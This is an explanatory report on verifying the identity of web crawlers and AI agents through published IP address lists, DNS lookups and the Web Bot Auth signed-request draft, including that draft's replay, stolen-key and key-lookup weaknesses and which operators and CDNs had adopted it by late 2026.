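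Anthropic's largest block is 216.73.216.0/22, which contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 addresses. In the following lines, a vertical bar marks the end of the 22 fixed bits:

```
216.73.216.0    11011000 01001001 110110|00 00000000   the block
216.73.217.40   11011000 01001001 110110|01 00101000   inside
216.73.220.5    11011000 01001001 110111|00 00000101   outside
```

The second address has the same first 22 bits as the block, so a "ClaudeBot" that connects from it passes. The third differs in the last fixed bit and fails. The block runs from 216.73.216.0 to 216.73.219.255, so a site that checked only for addresses beginning "216.73.216." would miss three quarters of it. Most programming languages have a library function for this test, which is safer than comparing text.

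GreyNoise advises sites to check an address against the list for the exact name they saw. One of Google's five files, user-triggered-fetchers.json, contains the App Engine addresses. If a site merges all five into a single list of "Google" addresses, somebody else's program on App Engine can pass as Googlebot. Using the list for the exact name prevents this, as matching the exact name does in DNS.

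*A JSON-Based Format for Publishing IP Ranges of Automated HTTP Clients* (Illyes, 2026) proposes a common format for these lists. Each file records when it was created and can label each block of addresses with the bots that use it. If blocks overlap, the smallest one containing the address applies. Under the draft, operators should republish the file at least every 24 hours, even if nothing has changed. Sites should download it about once a day, and never more than once an hour without permission. Illyes submitted the draft in April 2026 as an individual proposal, so it is not a standard.

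The draft also recommends keeping the DNS check, because an operator could list addresses that it doesn't hold. If a scraper published a list for "ExampleBot" that included some of Google's addresses, a site that imported the list would attribute Google's visits to ExampleBot. The forward and reverse lookups would show that the addresses belong to Google.

### What the operators publish

These are the lists of five large operators as they stood in August 2026, from counts by TrustMyIP, Wright and PPC Land:

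| Operator | Files | Contents | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Five, by type of crawler or fetcher | Very many addresses, including IPv6 | Days |
| OpenAI | Four, one per bot | About 1,900 addresses | Months (GPTBot's file: October 30, 2025) |
| Anthropic | One for three bots | 1,091 addresses | Days |
| Microsoft | One for seven crawlers | 28 IPv4 blocks | Since January 3, 2024 |
| Perplexity | Two | 32 addresses | Index crawler's file: February 2025 |

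Amazon had separate address lists for Amazonbot and its search crawler that month, and GreyNoise used both. Amazon offers a live address list and host names in amazonadbot.com for its advertising bot, so a site can use either method. *How to Identify Amazonbot*, an older guide on Amazon's cloud forum, also gives the two DNS lookups for Amazonbot.

Google is the only operator in the table that lists IPv6 addresses, although TrustMyIP contradicts itself about whether OpenAI does. TrustMyIP's tools report an IPv6 visitor calling itself ClaudeBot as inconclusive, because a list without IPv6 addresses could never contain it. This seems too generous, since an operator that crawled from IPv6 addresses would have good reason to list them. Such a visitor deserves at least as much suspicion as one from an unlisted IPv4 address.

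Anthropic's list did not exist when Radware warned about false Claude bots. Wright's description of Anthropic's support page in *Verify ClaudeBot IP Addresses* suggests the list appeared between late February and early April 2026. Anthropic now states that a source address on the list "indicates that the crawler is coming from Anthropic". Radware advised checking Claude bots with a two-way DNS lookup, but Anthropic documents no host names for them, so a site that followed this advice strictly would refuse every genuine ClaudeBot.

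According to Wright, site owners often see ClaudeBot coming from a Google Cloud address and wrongly conclude that it is an impostor. Of the 23 blocks on Anthropic's list, 18 are in Google Cloud and three are in Microsoft's Azure. The Google blocks contain one address each and the Azure blocks contain 48 in total, so together they account for 66 of the 1,091 addresses, or 6%. The block 216.73.216.0/22 contains 94%. Wright is therefore mistaken in saying, based on the number of blocks, that most ClaudeBot addresses are in the cloud. The list doesn't show how much traffic comes from each block.

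Still, the warning is sound. Kim and colleagues suspected forgery whenever a visit came from outside the network that supplied over 90% of a bot's traffic. If most of ClaudeBot's visits come from the large address block, that rule would flag its genuine visits from Google Cloud as suspected forgeries.

Third-party address lists can be worse than no list. Wright found that a widely cited bot database gives three /16 blocks for ClaudeBot, none of which is on Anthropic's own list. A site that relied on those blocks would accept an impostor from any of 196,608 unrelated addresses and reject the real crawler.

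A match on a shared list identifies the company but not the bot. ClaudeBot, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot are all on Anthropic's one list, so the site has to read the bot's name in the user agent string. The site can reasonably trust that name once the address has matched, because the request then comes from Anthropic, which wrote the string. OpenAI has a list for each bot, but according to TrustMyIP, several address blocks appear on both GPTBot's and OAI-SearchBot's lists. A firewall rule that blocks GPTBot's addresses would therefore also block some of the OAI-SearchBot visits that put a site into ChatGPT's search results.

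For the same reason, address lists are a clumsy way to opt out of AI training. Anthropic adds that blocking its addresses prevents its bots from reading a site's robots.txt file.

### What an out-of-date list costs

When a site's list lacks some of the operator's addresses, genuine bots using those addresses fail the check along with the impostors. Most requests in a bot's name are usually genuine, so even if only a small fraction of them fail, the number of genuine requests affected can be surprisingly large.

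If 5.7% of 100,000 requests in the names of AI bots are forged, the share that HUMAN Security reported, then 5,700 are forged and 94,300 are genuine. If the published address list misses 1% of the genuine requests, 943 of them fail the check along with all the forged ones, so 14% of the 6,643 failures are genuine. If the list misses only 0.1%, under 2% of the failures are genuine.

In general, if a fraction *f* of the requests is forged and the list misses a fraction *m* of the genuine ones, the genuine share of the failures is

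(1 − *f*)*m* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*m*).

The result depends heavily on how often impostors use the name. The first and last rows below use HUMAN Security's figures for ChatGPT-User and GPTBot:

| Forged share of requests | Genuine share of failures if the list misses 1% | If it misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 16.4% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 5.7% | 14.2% | 1.6% |
| 1.5% | 39.6% | 6.2% |

The values of *m* are assumptions, but a site can set an upper limit for its own list. The share of genuine requests that the list misses cannot exceed the share of all requests that fail the check. HUMAN Security classed only about 0.1% of the requests in the names of DuckDuckGo's bots as forged, so its information on those bots must have been nearly complete. Its overall figure is slightly less certain. If its lists missed 1% of the genuine requests, about 17% of the requests it classed as forged were genuine.

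Real errors are also more clustered than in this calculation. When an operator starts using a new machine, every request from that machine fails the check until the site has the new list. A newspaper that blocks every request that fails could lose most of a search crawler's visits for a week before they return to normal.

The delay can arise on either side. Entireweb's *Googlebot's IP Addresses JSON File Is Updated Within A Few Days* reports that Illyes once said Google exported its list weekly, so it was accurate to within a few days. Google then began updating the file's date every week, even if the addresses were the same, because people kept asking whether the list was current. An old date doesn't prove that a list is wrong. Microsoft's list is dated January 2024, possibly because Bingbot's addresses haven't changed since then. Wright considers a miss on that list "barely evidence of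 anything", which is a stronger claim than the date alone justifies. However, a site owner cannot tell from an old date whether the addresses are unchanged or the list has been neglected. Illyes has proposed updating the date daily, which would solve this.

Sites can fail to keep up with changes to the published lists. Google moved its lists to a new web address in 2026 and renamed googlebot.json to common-crawlers.json. TrustMyIP warns that a script with the old file name now finds nothing and gives no error. Depending on how it was written, such a script might reject all genuine Googlebot requests or let in every impostor. A well-designed program keeps the last good copy and alerts someone when a download fails. GreyNoise recommends that sites assign each list to a particular person and set a schedule for downloading it.

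Old log entries need to be checked against the address lists published at the time, because an address that a crawler used last year and has since given up will fail a check against today's list. Wright knows of no open archive of past lists, so anyone who may later have to establish who visited a site should save each day's lists along with the logs.

### What a matching address leaves open

An out-of-date list can also let impostors in. Many bots run on rented cloud machines, and when an operator gives up an address, the cloud company can rent it to somebody else. Until the operator removes the address from its list, the new tenant can use the bot's name and pass the address check.

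*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a related weakness. When a bot's operator rents addresses from a cloud company, the company publishes them as part of its ranges and the operator publishes them as its own, with little to prove that it is really the tenant. The operator could buy its own block, but that takes a lot of money, time and expertise, and the block may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. The draft, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, proposes signing requests instead.

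Cloudflare accepts an address list from a bot's owner only if nobody else uses the addresses. This rules out a service whose requests leave from a pool shared with other cloud customers. The site can do little about this, because exempting the whole pool would also exempt the other customers, some of whom may be impostors.

Small operators often lack dedicated addresses. In *Create Cloudflare Verified Bot*, Stone asked the makers of ClickUp, a project management program, for help with automatic notifications that Cloudflare was blocking. ClickUp had no dedicated addresses for them, so Stone could let them through only by exempting every request from the network they came from. A large AI company can avoid this problem by using a block of addresses like 216.73.216.0/22, but a start-up with one crawler on a rented machine may have a different address next month.

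No published list of addresses can cover an agent that runs on its user's computer. CHEQ, a company that sells bot detection, describes browser extensions and AI browsers that work through the user's connection, with the user's cookies and logged-in accounts. Their requests come from home and office addresses that no AI company could sensibly list as its own. A site that checks addresses can recognise a browsing agent that runs on its operator's machines, such as one of Google's, but an agent on a user's laptop has the same address as the user. If that agent did give an AI company's name, it would fail the check just as an impostor would.

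Even a perfect match only shows whose machine sent the request. In January 2025, the owner of a recipe website reported visits from 124 Bingbot addresses, all on Microsoft's list. The visitors used the site's search function for phrases unrelated to food, such as "wells fargo zelle" and "alabama average temperature by month". Other owners in the same discussion, *Verified Bingbot IPs are spamming my site* (2025), reported similar visits. One said the visits had strained the site's memory, and several blocked Bingbot.

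Nobody in the discussion established the cause. Bingbot may have been following links that someone had planted elsewhere on the web with the search terms already in them. In that case the crawler was genuine, and whoever planted the links chose the search terms. Microsoft's engineers did not suggest that the visitors were impostors. They advised one owner to disallow /search in robots.txt, but this did not help another owner whose search box was on every page.

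## Signed requests: how Web Bot Auth works and where it fails

Web Bot Auth is a draft standard that lets bots sign their web requests with a secret key. Sites can then recognise a bot by its signature instead of by the addresses of its machines, even if it moves to new machines or shares them with strangers. The standard is useful for honest bots that want sites to know them from one visit to the next, but it can't force anyone else to sign.

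The IETF's *WG Action*, the notice that set up the working group responsible for Web Bot Auth, listed milestones for April 2026. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on September 1, 2026, as version 00, so details may still change. The draft applies a finished standard, *HTTP Message Signatures* by Backman, Richer and Sporny, which defines how to sign parts of any HTTP message but leaves each application to choose which parts to sign and where to find the keys. Web Bot Auth makes those choices for bots.

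### Publishing the keys

An operator publishes its public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed path on its domain (`/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`). A test example in the draft uses the made-up domain signature-agent.test, which has this directory:

```
{"keys": [{
  "kty": "OKP",
  "crv": "Ed25519",
  "kid": "poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U",
  "x": "JrQLj5P_89iXES9-vFgrIy29clF9CC_oPPsw3c5D0bs",
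  "use": "sig"
}]}
```

The `x` field holds the public key. The fields `kty` and `crv` identify the type of key, here one for the Ed25519 signature scheme, and `use` gives its purpose. The key's name, `kid`, is its thumbprint, a short code that anyone can recompute from the key, so a site can spot a mislabelled key.

Another example in the draft shows the same `x` as the key above but a different `kid`, so one of the two must be mislabelled. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) proposes a file in which sites would state their terms and prices for bots, and describes a prototype that uses Web Bot Auth to identify visitors. The prototype recomputed the thumbprint shown above and got the same result, so the mistake is in the other example.

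### One signed request

A request signed with this key could look like this:

```
GET /news/today HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
User-Agent: ExampleBot/1.0
Signature-Agent: bot="https://signature-agent.test"
Signature-Input: bot=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="bot")
  ;created=1796126400
  ;expires=1796126700
  ;keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"
  ;alg="ed25519"
  ;nonce="..."
  ;tag="web-bot-auth"
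Signature: bot=:...:
```

Three dots replace the nonce and the signature, which are long, random-looking strings. A real Signature-Input header would be a single line.

The agent does not sign the request exactly as it sends it. Proxies along the way may reorder the headers, change capital letters or convert the request to another version of HTTP, and a signature over the original bytes would then fail for no good reason. Instead, the agent builds a separate text, the signature base, which contains only the parts it wants to protect, in a strict format:

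```
"@authority": example.com
"signature-agent";key="bot": "https://signature-agent.test"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="bot")
  ;created=1796126400
  ;expires=1796126700
  ;keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"
  ;alg="ed25519"
  ;nonce="..."
  ;tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The site later builds the same text from the request it receives. The fields have these meanings:

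| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `@authority` | The host that the request is for |
| `signature-agent` | The web address that leads to the operator's keys |
| `bot` | A label that links the three signature headers |
| `@signature-params` | The list of signed parts, followed by details of the signature |
| `created` | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here noon UTC on December 1, 2026) |
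| `expires` | The time after which sites should refuse the signature (here five minutes later) |
| `keyid` | The thumbprint of the key that verifies the signature |
| `alg` | The signature scheme (optional) |
| `nonce` | A random value for this signature alone (optional) |
| `tag` | A marker that this is a Web Bot Auth signature, since HTTP signatures have other uses |
| `Signature` | The signature itself, 64 bytes written as text |

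The last line of the signature base always contains the signature's details, including its expiry date, so nobody can extend the expiry date without invalidating the signature. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last at most 24 hours.

Write *M* for the signature base, *K*ₛ for the private key and *K*ᵥ for the public key. The agent computes

*S* = sign(*M*, *K*ₛ)

and sends *S* in the Signature header. The site rebuilds the base from what it received, which gives *M*′, and computes verify(*M*′, *K*ᵥ, *S*). The answer is "true" if *M*′ is identical to *M* and the two keys belong together.

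The signature base in this example omits the path and the user agent string, so the signature would still be valid if someone changed either. This is the protocol's main weakness in practice.

### Checking the signature

When a signed request arrives, the site goes through these steps:

1. Read the three signature headers and pick out the signature tagged `web-bot-auth`.
2. Check that the signature covers the required parts and that its dates are acceptable.
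3. Look for the key named in `keyid` among the keys stored for the address in Signature-Agent. If it isn't there, the site can download the key directory.
4. Rebuild the signature base and verify the signature.

The site and the bot need no earlier contact, because the request includes the location of the bot's keys. After the first visit, the site can verify signatures using its stored copy of the key directory. In Chowdhury's tests on one processor core, verifying an Ed25519 signature took about 120 microseconds, and the whole identity check added 0.2 milliseconds to a request. The server could handle about 3,000 signed requests per second, down from 15,900 with no checks, which is still plenty for most sites. But rejecting a forged signature took about as long as accepting a good one, so an attacker could try to overload a server with forgeries. Checking the dates first takes almost no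 time and filters out some of them.

Meunier and Major advise sites to keep three outcomes apart:

| Outcome | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| Verified | The signature, key and dates all pass |
| Invalid | The signature doesn't match the text, has expired or leaves out a required part |
| Unverified | The site can't decide, for example because it can't reach the directory |

A site should treat a request whose signature it cannot check much as it would have before signatures existed, by looking at addresses, DNS and the visitor's behaviour. If it counted such requests as invalid, it would turn away a genuine bot whenever the bot's directory was down. Counting them as verified would be worse, because an impostor could get in by naming a directory that nobody can reach.

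### What a valid signature proves

Downloading the directory over an encrypted connection shows that the host in the URL was serving those keys at that time. Verifying the signature shows that someone with the matching private key signed the covered parts of the request. Together, the two checks prove that a holder of a key published at that URL signed those parts.

Valid signatures don't prove who operates the agent. An impostor could register gptbot-crawler.example, publish a key there and sign every request with it. It could also call itself GPTBot in the user agent string, which the signature needn't cover. A site that checked only that the signature was valid would let this impostor in, just as a careless DNS check lets in googlebot.com.impostor.example. The site needs some other reason to connect the key's URL with a company, such as knowing that OpenAI owns the domain.

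Sometimes the owner of the domain isn't the agent's operator. A draft submitted to the IETF describes hosted key directories, in which one registry publishes the public keys of many small operators, who keep the private keys themselves. Web Bot Auth also lets an agent name a key file at any path instead of the fixed location. On a host where customers can upload files, such a key may belong to a customer. Sites should therefore record the URL of the keys, including the path but leaving out anything after a question mark. If they kept that part, an agent could change it with each request and get unlimited identities from one key file.

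A signature also doesn't show that the agent is benign. An operator whose URL has a bad reputation can set up another one, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a signature doesn't show that an AI model is involved either, because an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity. An agent can also sign a statement of its purpose, such as "search", but Chowdhury notes that the signature proves only who made the statement and that nobody altered it.

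The signature also doesn't show whether anyone authorized the request. If a browsing agent signs an order for concert tickets, the seller can tell which URL's key signed it but not whether a customer asked for tickets. Showing that a user delegated the task requires a separate mechanism.

A site can make many decisions without knowing who is behind a URL. If one URL's agent requests too many pages, for example, the site can slow down or block that URL. Signed visits are also harder to credit to the wrong party. A scraper can make Google's visits look like its own by putting Google's IP addresses on its own list. Copying Google's public key into its own directory wouldn't have this effect, because the signed text in Google's requests would contain Google's URL.

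### Replaying a captured signature

Anyone who sees a signed request can copy its signature. The signature in the example covers the host but not the path, so an attacker could copy the three signature headers to a new request for any page on example.com, and the signature would still be valid. The attacker could also change the method and add a body, turning a request to read the news into an attempt to log in.

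Covering the host prevents the most obvious abuse. A malicious site that a bot visits can't reuse the bot's signature at a bank, because the signed text names a different host. Encryption also hides requests from most outsiders, so replaying a signature is easiest for whoever runs a system that handles the decrypted request, such as a proxy on the bot's side or a content delivery network on the site's side, and for anyone who can read that system's logs.

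Agents can limit replay by signing more of the request:

| Signed parts | What someone with a copy can still send to the site |
|---|---|
| `@authority` | Any method, path and body |
| `@authority`, `@method`, `@path` | The same method and path, with any query string or body |
| `@method`, `@target-uri` (the full address) | The same method and address, with any body |
| `@method`, `@target-uri`, `content-digest` | The same method, address and body |

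The `content-digest` header contains a hash of the body. The signature protects only the header, so the site has to hash the body it received and compare the result with the hash in the header. Otherwise, someone could change an order from one ticket to ten and leave the old hash in place.

Most of this is optional. The draft requires agents to sign the host or the full address, and the address of their keys. It leaves out the body so that agents don't have to hold a long upload in memory while they hash it. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for bot operators that still refers to an older version of the draft, tells them to cover at least the host (`@authority`). Operators who sign only the minimum will send signatures that work on every page of the site.

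Even when an agent signs every part of a request, someone else can resend an exact copy. An expiry time limits how long this works. If each request includes a nonce, the site can block copies entirely by refusing any nonce it has already accepted, but it has to store each one until its signature expires. At 1,000 signed requests a second, a site would have to store 86.4 million nonces if signatures lasted 24 hours, or 300,000 with Chowdhury's five-minute limit.

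The order of the checks matters too. An early version of Chowdhury's prototype accepted two identical signed requests if they arrived while it was still downloading the key. The corrected version reserves the nonce before downloading the key, so only one request can succeed. Because this stores nonces from requests that may turn out to be forged, a site has to limit how many it holds.

A nonce does not protect against a dishonest company working for the site. In *Replay attacks on HTTP Signatures*, Hoyland and Patton consider a website that uses two cloud providers, A and B. A bot sends a signed request to A, which forwards a copy to B while posing as the bot. The providers don't share their records, so B has no record of the nonce and accepts the request. If the site charged bots $0.02 per request, a malicious provider could run up a $1,000 bill with 50,000 copies.

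*HTTP Signature Component for TLS Channel Binding* (2025) proposes a remedy that ties each signature to one encrypted connection. The two ends of the connection can derive a 32-byte value from it that nobody else knows, and the bot would include this value in the signature base. If A copied the bot's signature and sent it to B, the signature would fail because A's connection to B has a different value from the bot's connection to A.

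However, a legitimate proxy causes the same mismatch if it opens its own encrypted connection to the site, because the site then sees a different value from the one the bot signed. Hoyland and Patton had no solution for this. The value is also hard to obtain because many programming libraries hide connection details from the code that builds the request.

Patton (2025) wrote to the IETF's HTTP group in October that ordinary message signatures might not be secure enough for Web Bot Auth. A later reply, *Re: Binding HTTP signatures (RFC 9421) to TLS*, explains that the bot group favoured them because they are easy to implement and work through proxies. It suggests an optional value that ties the signature to the TLS connection, which the September 2026 draft does not include. Leaving it out seems reasonable for bots that only read free pages, since few cloud providers would risk their business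 to fake a crawler's visits. That argument is weaker when payments are involved, and the bot's operator cannot choose which providers a site uses.

### Stolen keys

A thief with the private key can sign any request he likes, so he doesn't need to copy signatures. Operators should therefore replace their keys regularly, so that a stolen key eventually stops working even if nobody noticed the theft. The operator adds the new key to the directory, starts signing with it, and later removes the old one. The directory's URL stays the same, so sites continue to treat the agent as the same visitor.

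If the operator discovers a theft, all it can do is remove the key and wait. Web Bot Auth has no revocation, meaning no way to tell sites at once that a key is no longer good. Sites keep a copy of the directory for as long as the operator's server allows, which is 24 hours in the draft's example. A theft could then unfold like this:

| Time | Event | Does the site accept the thief's signatures? |
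|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | The site downloads the directory and stores it for 24 hours | No theft yet |
| Monday, 09:00 | The thief copies the private key | Yes |
| Monday, 12:00 | The operator removes the key and publishes a new one | Yes |
| Monday, 20:00 | The site still uses its stored copy | Yes |
| Tuesday, 08:00 | The stored copy expires and the site downloads the new directory | No |

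The thief can use the key for 20 hours after the operator removes it. At a site that downloaded the directory just before noon on Monday, he could use it for almost 24 hours. If sites' downloads are spread evenly over the day, the average is 12 hours.

Meunier and Major call the lifetime of signatures "the only lever that acts faster". That is true for a captured signature, but shorter signature lifetimes don't help against a stolen key, since the thief can sign each new request with the current time. Storing the key directory for less time would help. If sites kept it for one hour, the thief could use the key for at most an hour after its removal. But sites would download the directory up to 24 times as often, and an outage would affect them sooner.

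The genuine bot may be able to make the stolen key stop working sooner by visiting the site. Its requests now carry the new key's thumbprint, which is missing from the site's stored copy of the directory, and the draft allows the site to download the directory again when it sees an unknown thumbprint. The new copy replaces the old one, so the site stops accepting the stolen key. But the site doesn't have to download it again, so the operator can't count on this.

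Signing is harder for agents that run on their users' computers. If an operator shipped its private key with the program, every user would have a copy, and one of them would surely extract it. The operator could instead keep the key on its own server and have the program get a signature from there for each request, but then it would have to decide which requests to sign. If the operator can solve this, websites can verify the agent by its signatures instead of relying on address lists.

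### Crediting the wrong URL

If a site's software makes the small mistake of looking up keys by thumbprint alone, an impostor can pass as a well-known agent without stealing a key.

Suppose an impostor publishes a key at impostor.example and makes one properly signed visit to a site. The site downloads the key directory and stores the key. On the next visit, the impostor signs with the same key but gives bigbot.example as its Signature-Agent. The site looks up the key's thumbprint, finds the stored key, and verifies the signature. It then credits the visit to bigbot.example because the request gives that URL.

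Every cryptographic step has worked, but the site has marked a forged name as verified. The real operator of bigbot.example can't detect the forgery or stop it by changing keys, because the site never downloads the operator's directory.

Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the URL and the key together. The site in this example would find that it had no such key for bigbot.example, download that directory, and see that the key wasn't there. Under the draft, the site would then treat the request as if the directory were down, and so couldn't credit the visit to bigbot.example. But a working directory without the key suggests that somebody is using the name falsely, unless the operator forgot to publish a new key before using it, while an unreachable directory is no evidence either way. A site would therefore do well to record which of the two happened.

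Test keys offer another way to sign under someone else's URL. The draft's example uses a key whose private half is published in the standard by Backman and colleagues. If an operator left the example key in its live directory, anybody could sign requests in its name. Sites should refuse known test keys.

### Downloading keys from a stranger's address

A site that looks up keys on demand makes a web request to an address that a stranger chose. That address could belong to a machine inside the site's own network, which outsiders can't reach but the site's server can. The stranger could also name a server that sends an enormous file, lists a huge number of keys, or answers so slowly that it ties up the site's connections.

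Sites can protect themselves by refusing to contact private network addresses and by limiting the size of the file, the number of keys and the time they will wait. Under the draft, they also must not follow redirects automatically, because a harmless-looking address could redirect to a dangerous one. When many requests name the same directory, the site should download it once for all of them. Otherwise an attacker could flood a victim's server by naming it in requests to thousands of sites.

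A site that cares about only a dozen agents can avoid most of these risks by downloading their directories on a schedule and never following an address from an incoming request. New and small bots would then remain unverified until somebody added them, so the site would lose one of the protocol's advantages, the ability to verify a bot it has never dealt with before.

An honest operator's directory can also go down. Sites should then keep using their stored copies, since an outage isn't evidence that the keys have changed. A site with no stored copy has to treat the agent's requests as unverified. If a download fails, Meunier and Major recommend that the site cache the failure for at most five minutes before trying again. They also suggest that sites vary when they refresh their copies, so that they don't all contact the same directory at once.

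The outage rule may help someone who steals a key. If the thief could then take the directory offline, sites that kept their old copies might keep accepting the key after 24 hours. A site that refused old copies would avoid this, but anyone who could take the directory offline could remove the real agent's verified status.

Operators cause some outages themselves. Many companies put bot protection on their whole domain, including the key directory. This protection may block a website's server from downloading the keys, because that server is also an automated client. Operators should let anyone fetch the directory without a signature.

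### Proxies that change signed fields

Many websites sit behind a proxy that rewrites requests. It may replace www.example.com with the name of an internal server, shorten the path, or sort the items in the query string to reuse cached pages. If the agent signed a part that the proxy changed, the site computes a different signature base and the genuine request fails the check.

This conflicts with the advice on replay, because each extra signed part is another that a proxy may alter. Signing the full address is especially risky because it includes the query string, which a proxy may reorder. An agent can instead sign the important query parameters individually, so that reordering them doesn't break the signature.

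The site can also have its proxy check the signature before changing the request, then pass on the result, for example in an extra header. The site must accept that header only from its own proxy, or an impostor could send the header with "verified" in it.

Backman and colleagues warn that repeated failures can lead site owners to turn off signature checks to get things working again. This may go unnoticed, because genuine requests succeed with or without the checks. They recommend testing with bad signatures as well as good ones.

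### Two signatures on one request

An agent sometimes works through a browser that another company runs on its own machines, and the agent and the browser may both sign the request. In an example from the draft, Alice's agent signs a request for a page and gives it to a remote browser. The browser adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's signature, and sends the request to the site.

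The site checks each signature separately, using the key from that signer's URL. If both are valid, they show that the agent signed its chosen parts of the request and that the browser sent a request containing the agent's signature. They don't show whether Alice's agent allowed the browser to act for it, because the signatures would look the same if the browser had obtained the signed request in some other way.

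When the browser signs the agent's signature, the draft requires it to also sign the agent's Signature-Input header and every part of the request that the agent signed. The signature bytes alone don't identify what the agent signed, because an attacker can construct a new key that makes an existing signature valid for a different message, as Backman and colleagues describe. If the browser has changed any part of the request that the agent signed, its own signature must not cover the agent's.

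A site can also misidentify the sender when a request carries more than one signature. Someone who captures a signed request can add a valid signature from their own key, and a site that checks only for one valid signature might mistake them for the agent or blame the agent for their request. If the site instead rejects every request that has a bad signature, an intermediary could block genuine requests by adding invalid signatures to them. A site should decide in advance whose signature it is looking for and ignore the others.

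### Requests without a signature

Most web requests have no signature. People's browsers don't sign their requests, and neither do many genuine bots. Meunier and Major conclude that a site can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature, including whether the sender is a person, a bot or someone trying to hide.

If a company announced that its crawler signs every request, an unsigned request under the crawler's name would be suspicious, though a proxy might have removed the headers or the company's signing system might have failed. Without such an announcement, a missing signature is not suspicious in itself, and the site has to rely on its older checks.

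An impostor can avoid signature checks by not signing its requests. If a site gives the same access to a signed GPTBot and to an unsigned visitor that calls itself GPTBot, checking signatures doesn't help. The site has to reserve something for signed requests, such as a higher rate limit or the right to submit forms. Chowdhury's prototype serves public pages to everyone but requires a signature for protected ones.

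A site asks for a signature by refusing the request and sending back an Accept-Signature header that lists the parts it wants the agent to sign. The header can include a nonce chosen by the site. A genuine agent can sign with that nonce and try again, which requires one more exchange, but someone who has only copied an old signature can't. The dishonest cloud provider in Hoyland and Patton's example could still get around this by passing the site's nonce to the bot as if it were the provider's own.

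## Which bots sign, which sites check, and who keeps the lists

By late 2026, OpenAI was signing its browsing agent's requests, Google was signing some of its agent's requests, and several large network companies were checking signatures for their customers. Crawlers have been slower to adopt signing. In March, Elimelech wrote in *web-bot-auth* (2026), a guide for site owners, that most legitimate bots, including Googlebot and Bingbot, did not yet sign.

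A signature ties a request to a URL, but someone still has to decide which URLs to accept. The companies that check the signatures now make much of that decision, which worries even some people who have no objection to the cryptography.

### Who signs

OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, each request has the three signature headers and points to keys on chatgpt.com. DataDome dates OpenAI's first signed requests to July 25, 2025. The signature that Willison logged ten days later expired after an hour. It covered the method and path as well as the host, which is more than the draft requires.

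OpenAI seems to give the key address in an older format, without the label that Meunier and Major's September 2026 draft requires. The draft allows sites to accept the old format but doesn't require them to, so a site that follows only the newest rules might fail to recognise OpenAI's browser.

The browser can also do more than it could in August 2026, when OpenAI noted that the browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments. By late November, OpenAI was encouraging sites that use HUMAN Security's products to let the verified browser sign in and check out.

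OpenAI documents its crawlers separately, by their user agent names. If a visitor calls itself GPTBot, the site should still check OpenAI's address list.

Google added instructions for verifying signatures to its documentation on May 4, 2026. According to *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, Google signs some of Google-Agent's requests, under the address agent.bot.goog. Google calls this an experiment because the draft may change and because sites have spent decades building systems around IP addresses and user agent strings. It recommends that sites keep checking both. An unsigned "Google-Agent" request may therefore be genuine, and a site that rejected all unsigned requests would turn away real users' agents.

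Anthropic and Amazon both publish lists of IP addresses that websites can use to check their bots, but it is unclear whether either company signs its bots' requests. An Amazon employee co-wrote a draft on describing signed bots, though this is only weak evidence that Amazon's own crawlers sign their requests.

Some smaller services also sign their requests. Anchor, which runs browsers for other companies' AI agents, signs every session's traffic with its own key. This identifies Anchor and not the customer, so a site that blocks Anchor's URL because of one customer's conduct blocks all the others too. An entry in Cloudflare's bot directory, *Scanning links for malicious intent*, gives a key address on the domain of the security company Check Point. Cloudflare also signs requests from its own URL Scanner. In Cloudflare's example, the scanner has the user agent string of Chrome on Windows,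 so a site would have to recognise it by the signature.

These examples don't show how much bot traffic is signed. Google doesn't say how large its signed subset is. Cloudflare charts requests from individual agents, including ChatGPT agent, but those charts can't show what share of all bots sign.

### What a valid signature gets a bot

Most site owners will leave the checking to the company that delivers or protects their site. OpenAI names four services that verify its browser automatically:

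| Service | Name of the agent there | How the site owner lets it in |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | ChatGPT Agent | No action needed |
| Akamai | ChatGPT Agent | Create a custom bot category for it and set the category to "Allow" |
| Cloudflare | "dots, OpenAI" or "ChatGPT Operator" | Allow it under "Personal Agents", or write a firewall rule |
| HUMAN Security | ChatGPT Agent | Switch on its rule and select "Allow" |

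A site owner who searches these menus for "Cloud browser" may not find it, because the signature identifies a URL and each service attaches its own label to that URL.

Amazon's firewall, AWS WAF, added signature checks in November 2025, according to Elimelech. It admits verified AI agents by default but checks signatures only for sites on CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network. OpenAI has no specific instructions for Amazon's or Fastly's customers. It advises sites whose provider doesn't recognise the browser to verify the signatures themselves.

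Vercel and AWS let recognised agents in unless the site owner decides otherwise. This gives the intermediaries a lot of influence, because an owner who never opens the settings has in effect accepted the defaults.

The checks also differ in strictness. In March 2026, Elimelech found that Cloudflare accepted only Ed25519 signatures and did not check nonces. Cloudflare relied instead on short signature lifetimes and recommended about one minute. The signature in Willison's log lasted about an hour, and its nonce would not have prevented replay at a site that relied on such a check.

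Where speed matters, Google suggests that a site respond first and verify the signature afterwards, then apply any penalty to the caller's later requests. This is reasonable for a public page, but an order or login needs to be checked before it goes through. The penalty may also miss an impostor, because a failed signature doesn't identify its sender. That leaves the site little to act on except the network address, which the impostor can change.

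### The working group

The IETF held a formal session on authenticating bots in Madrid on July 21, 2025. According to the IETF's minutes, Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare told the meeting that 30% of traffic came from neither humans nor browsers, and described the faults of the existing checks.

The working group, which started on October 23, 2025, is standardising a way for bots to prove their identity. Its charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers search and AI training crawlers, web archivers, link checkers, and agents that act for users. It excludes authenticating those users, tracking or assigning bots' reputations, and telling unsigned bots from people.

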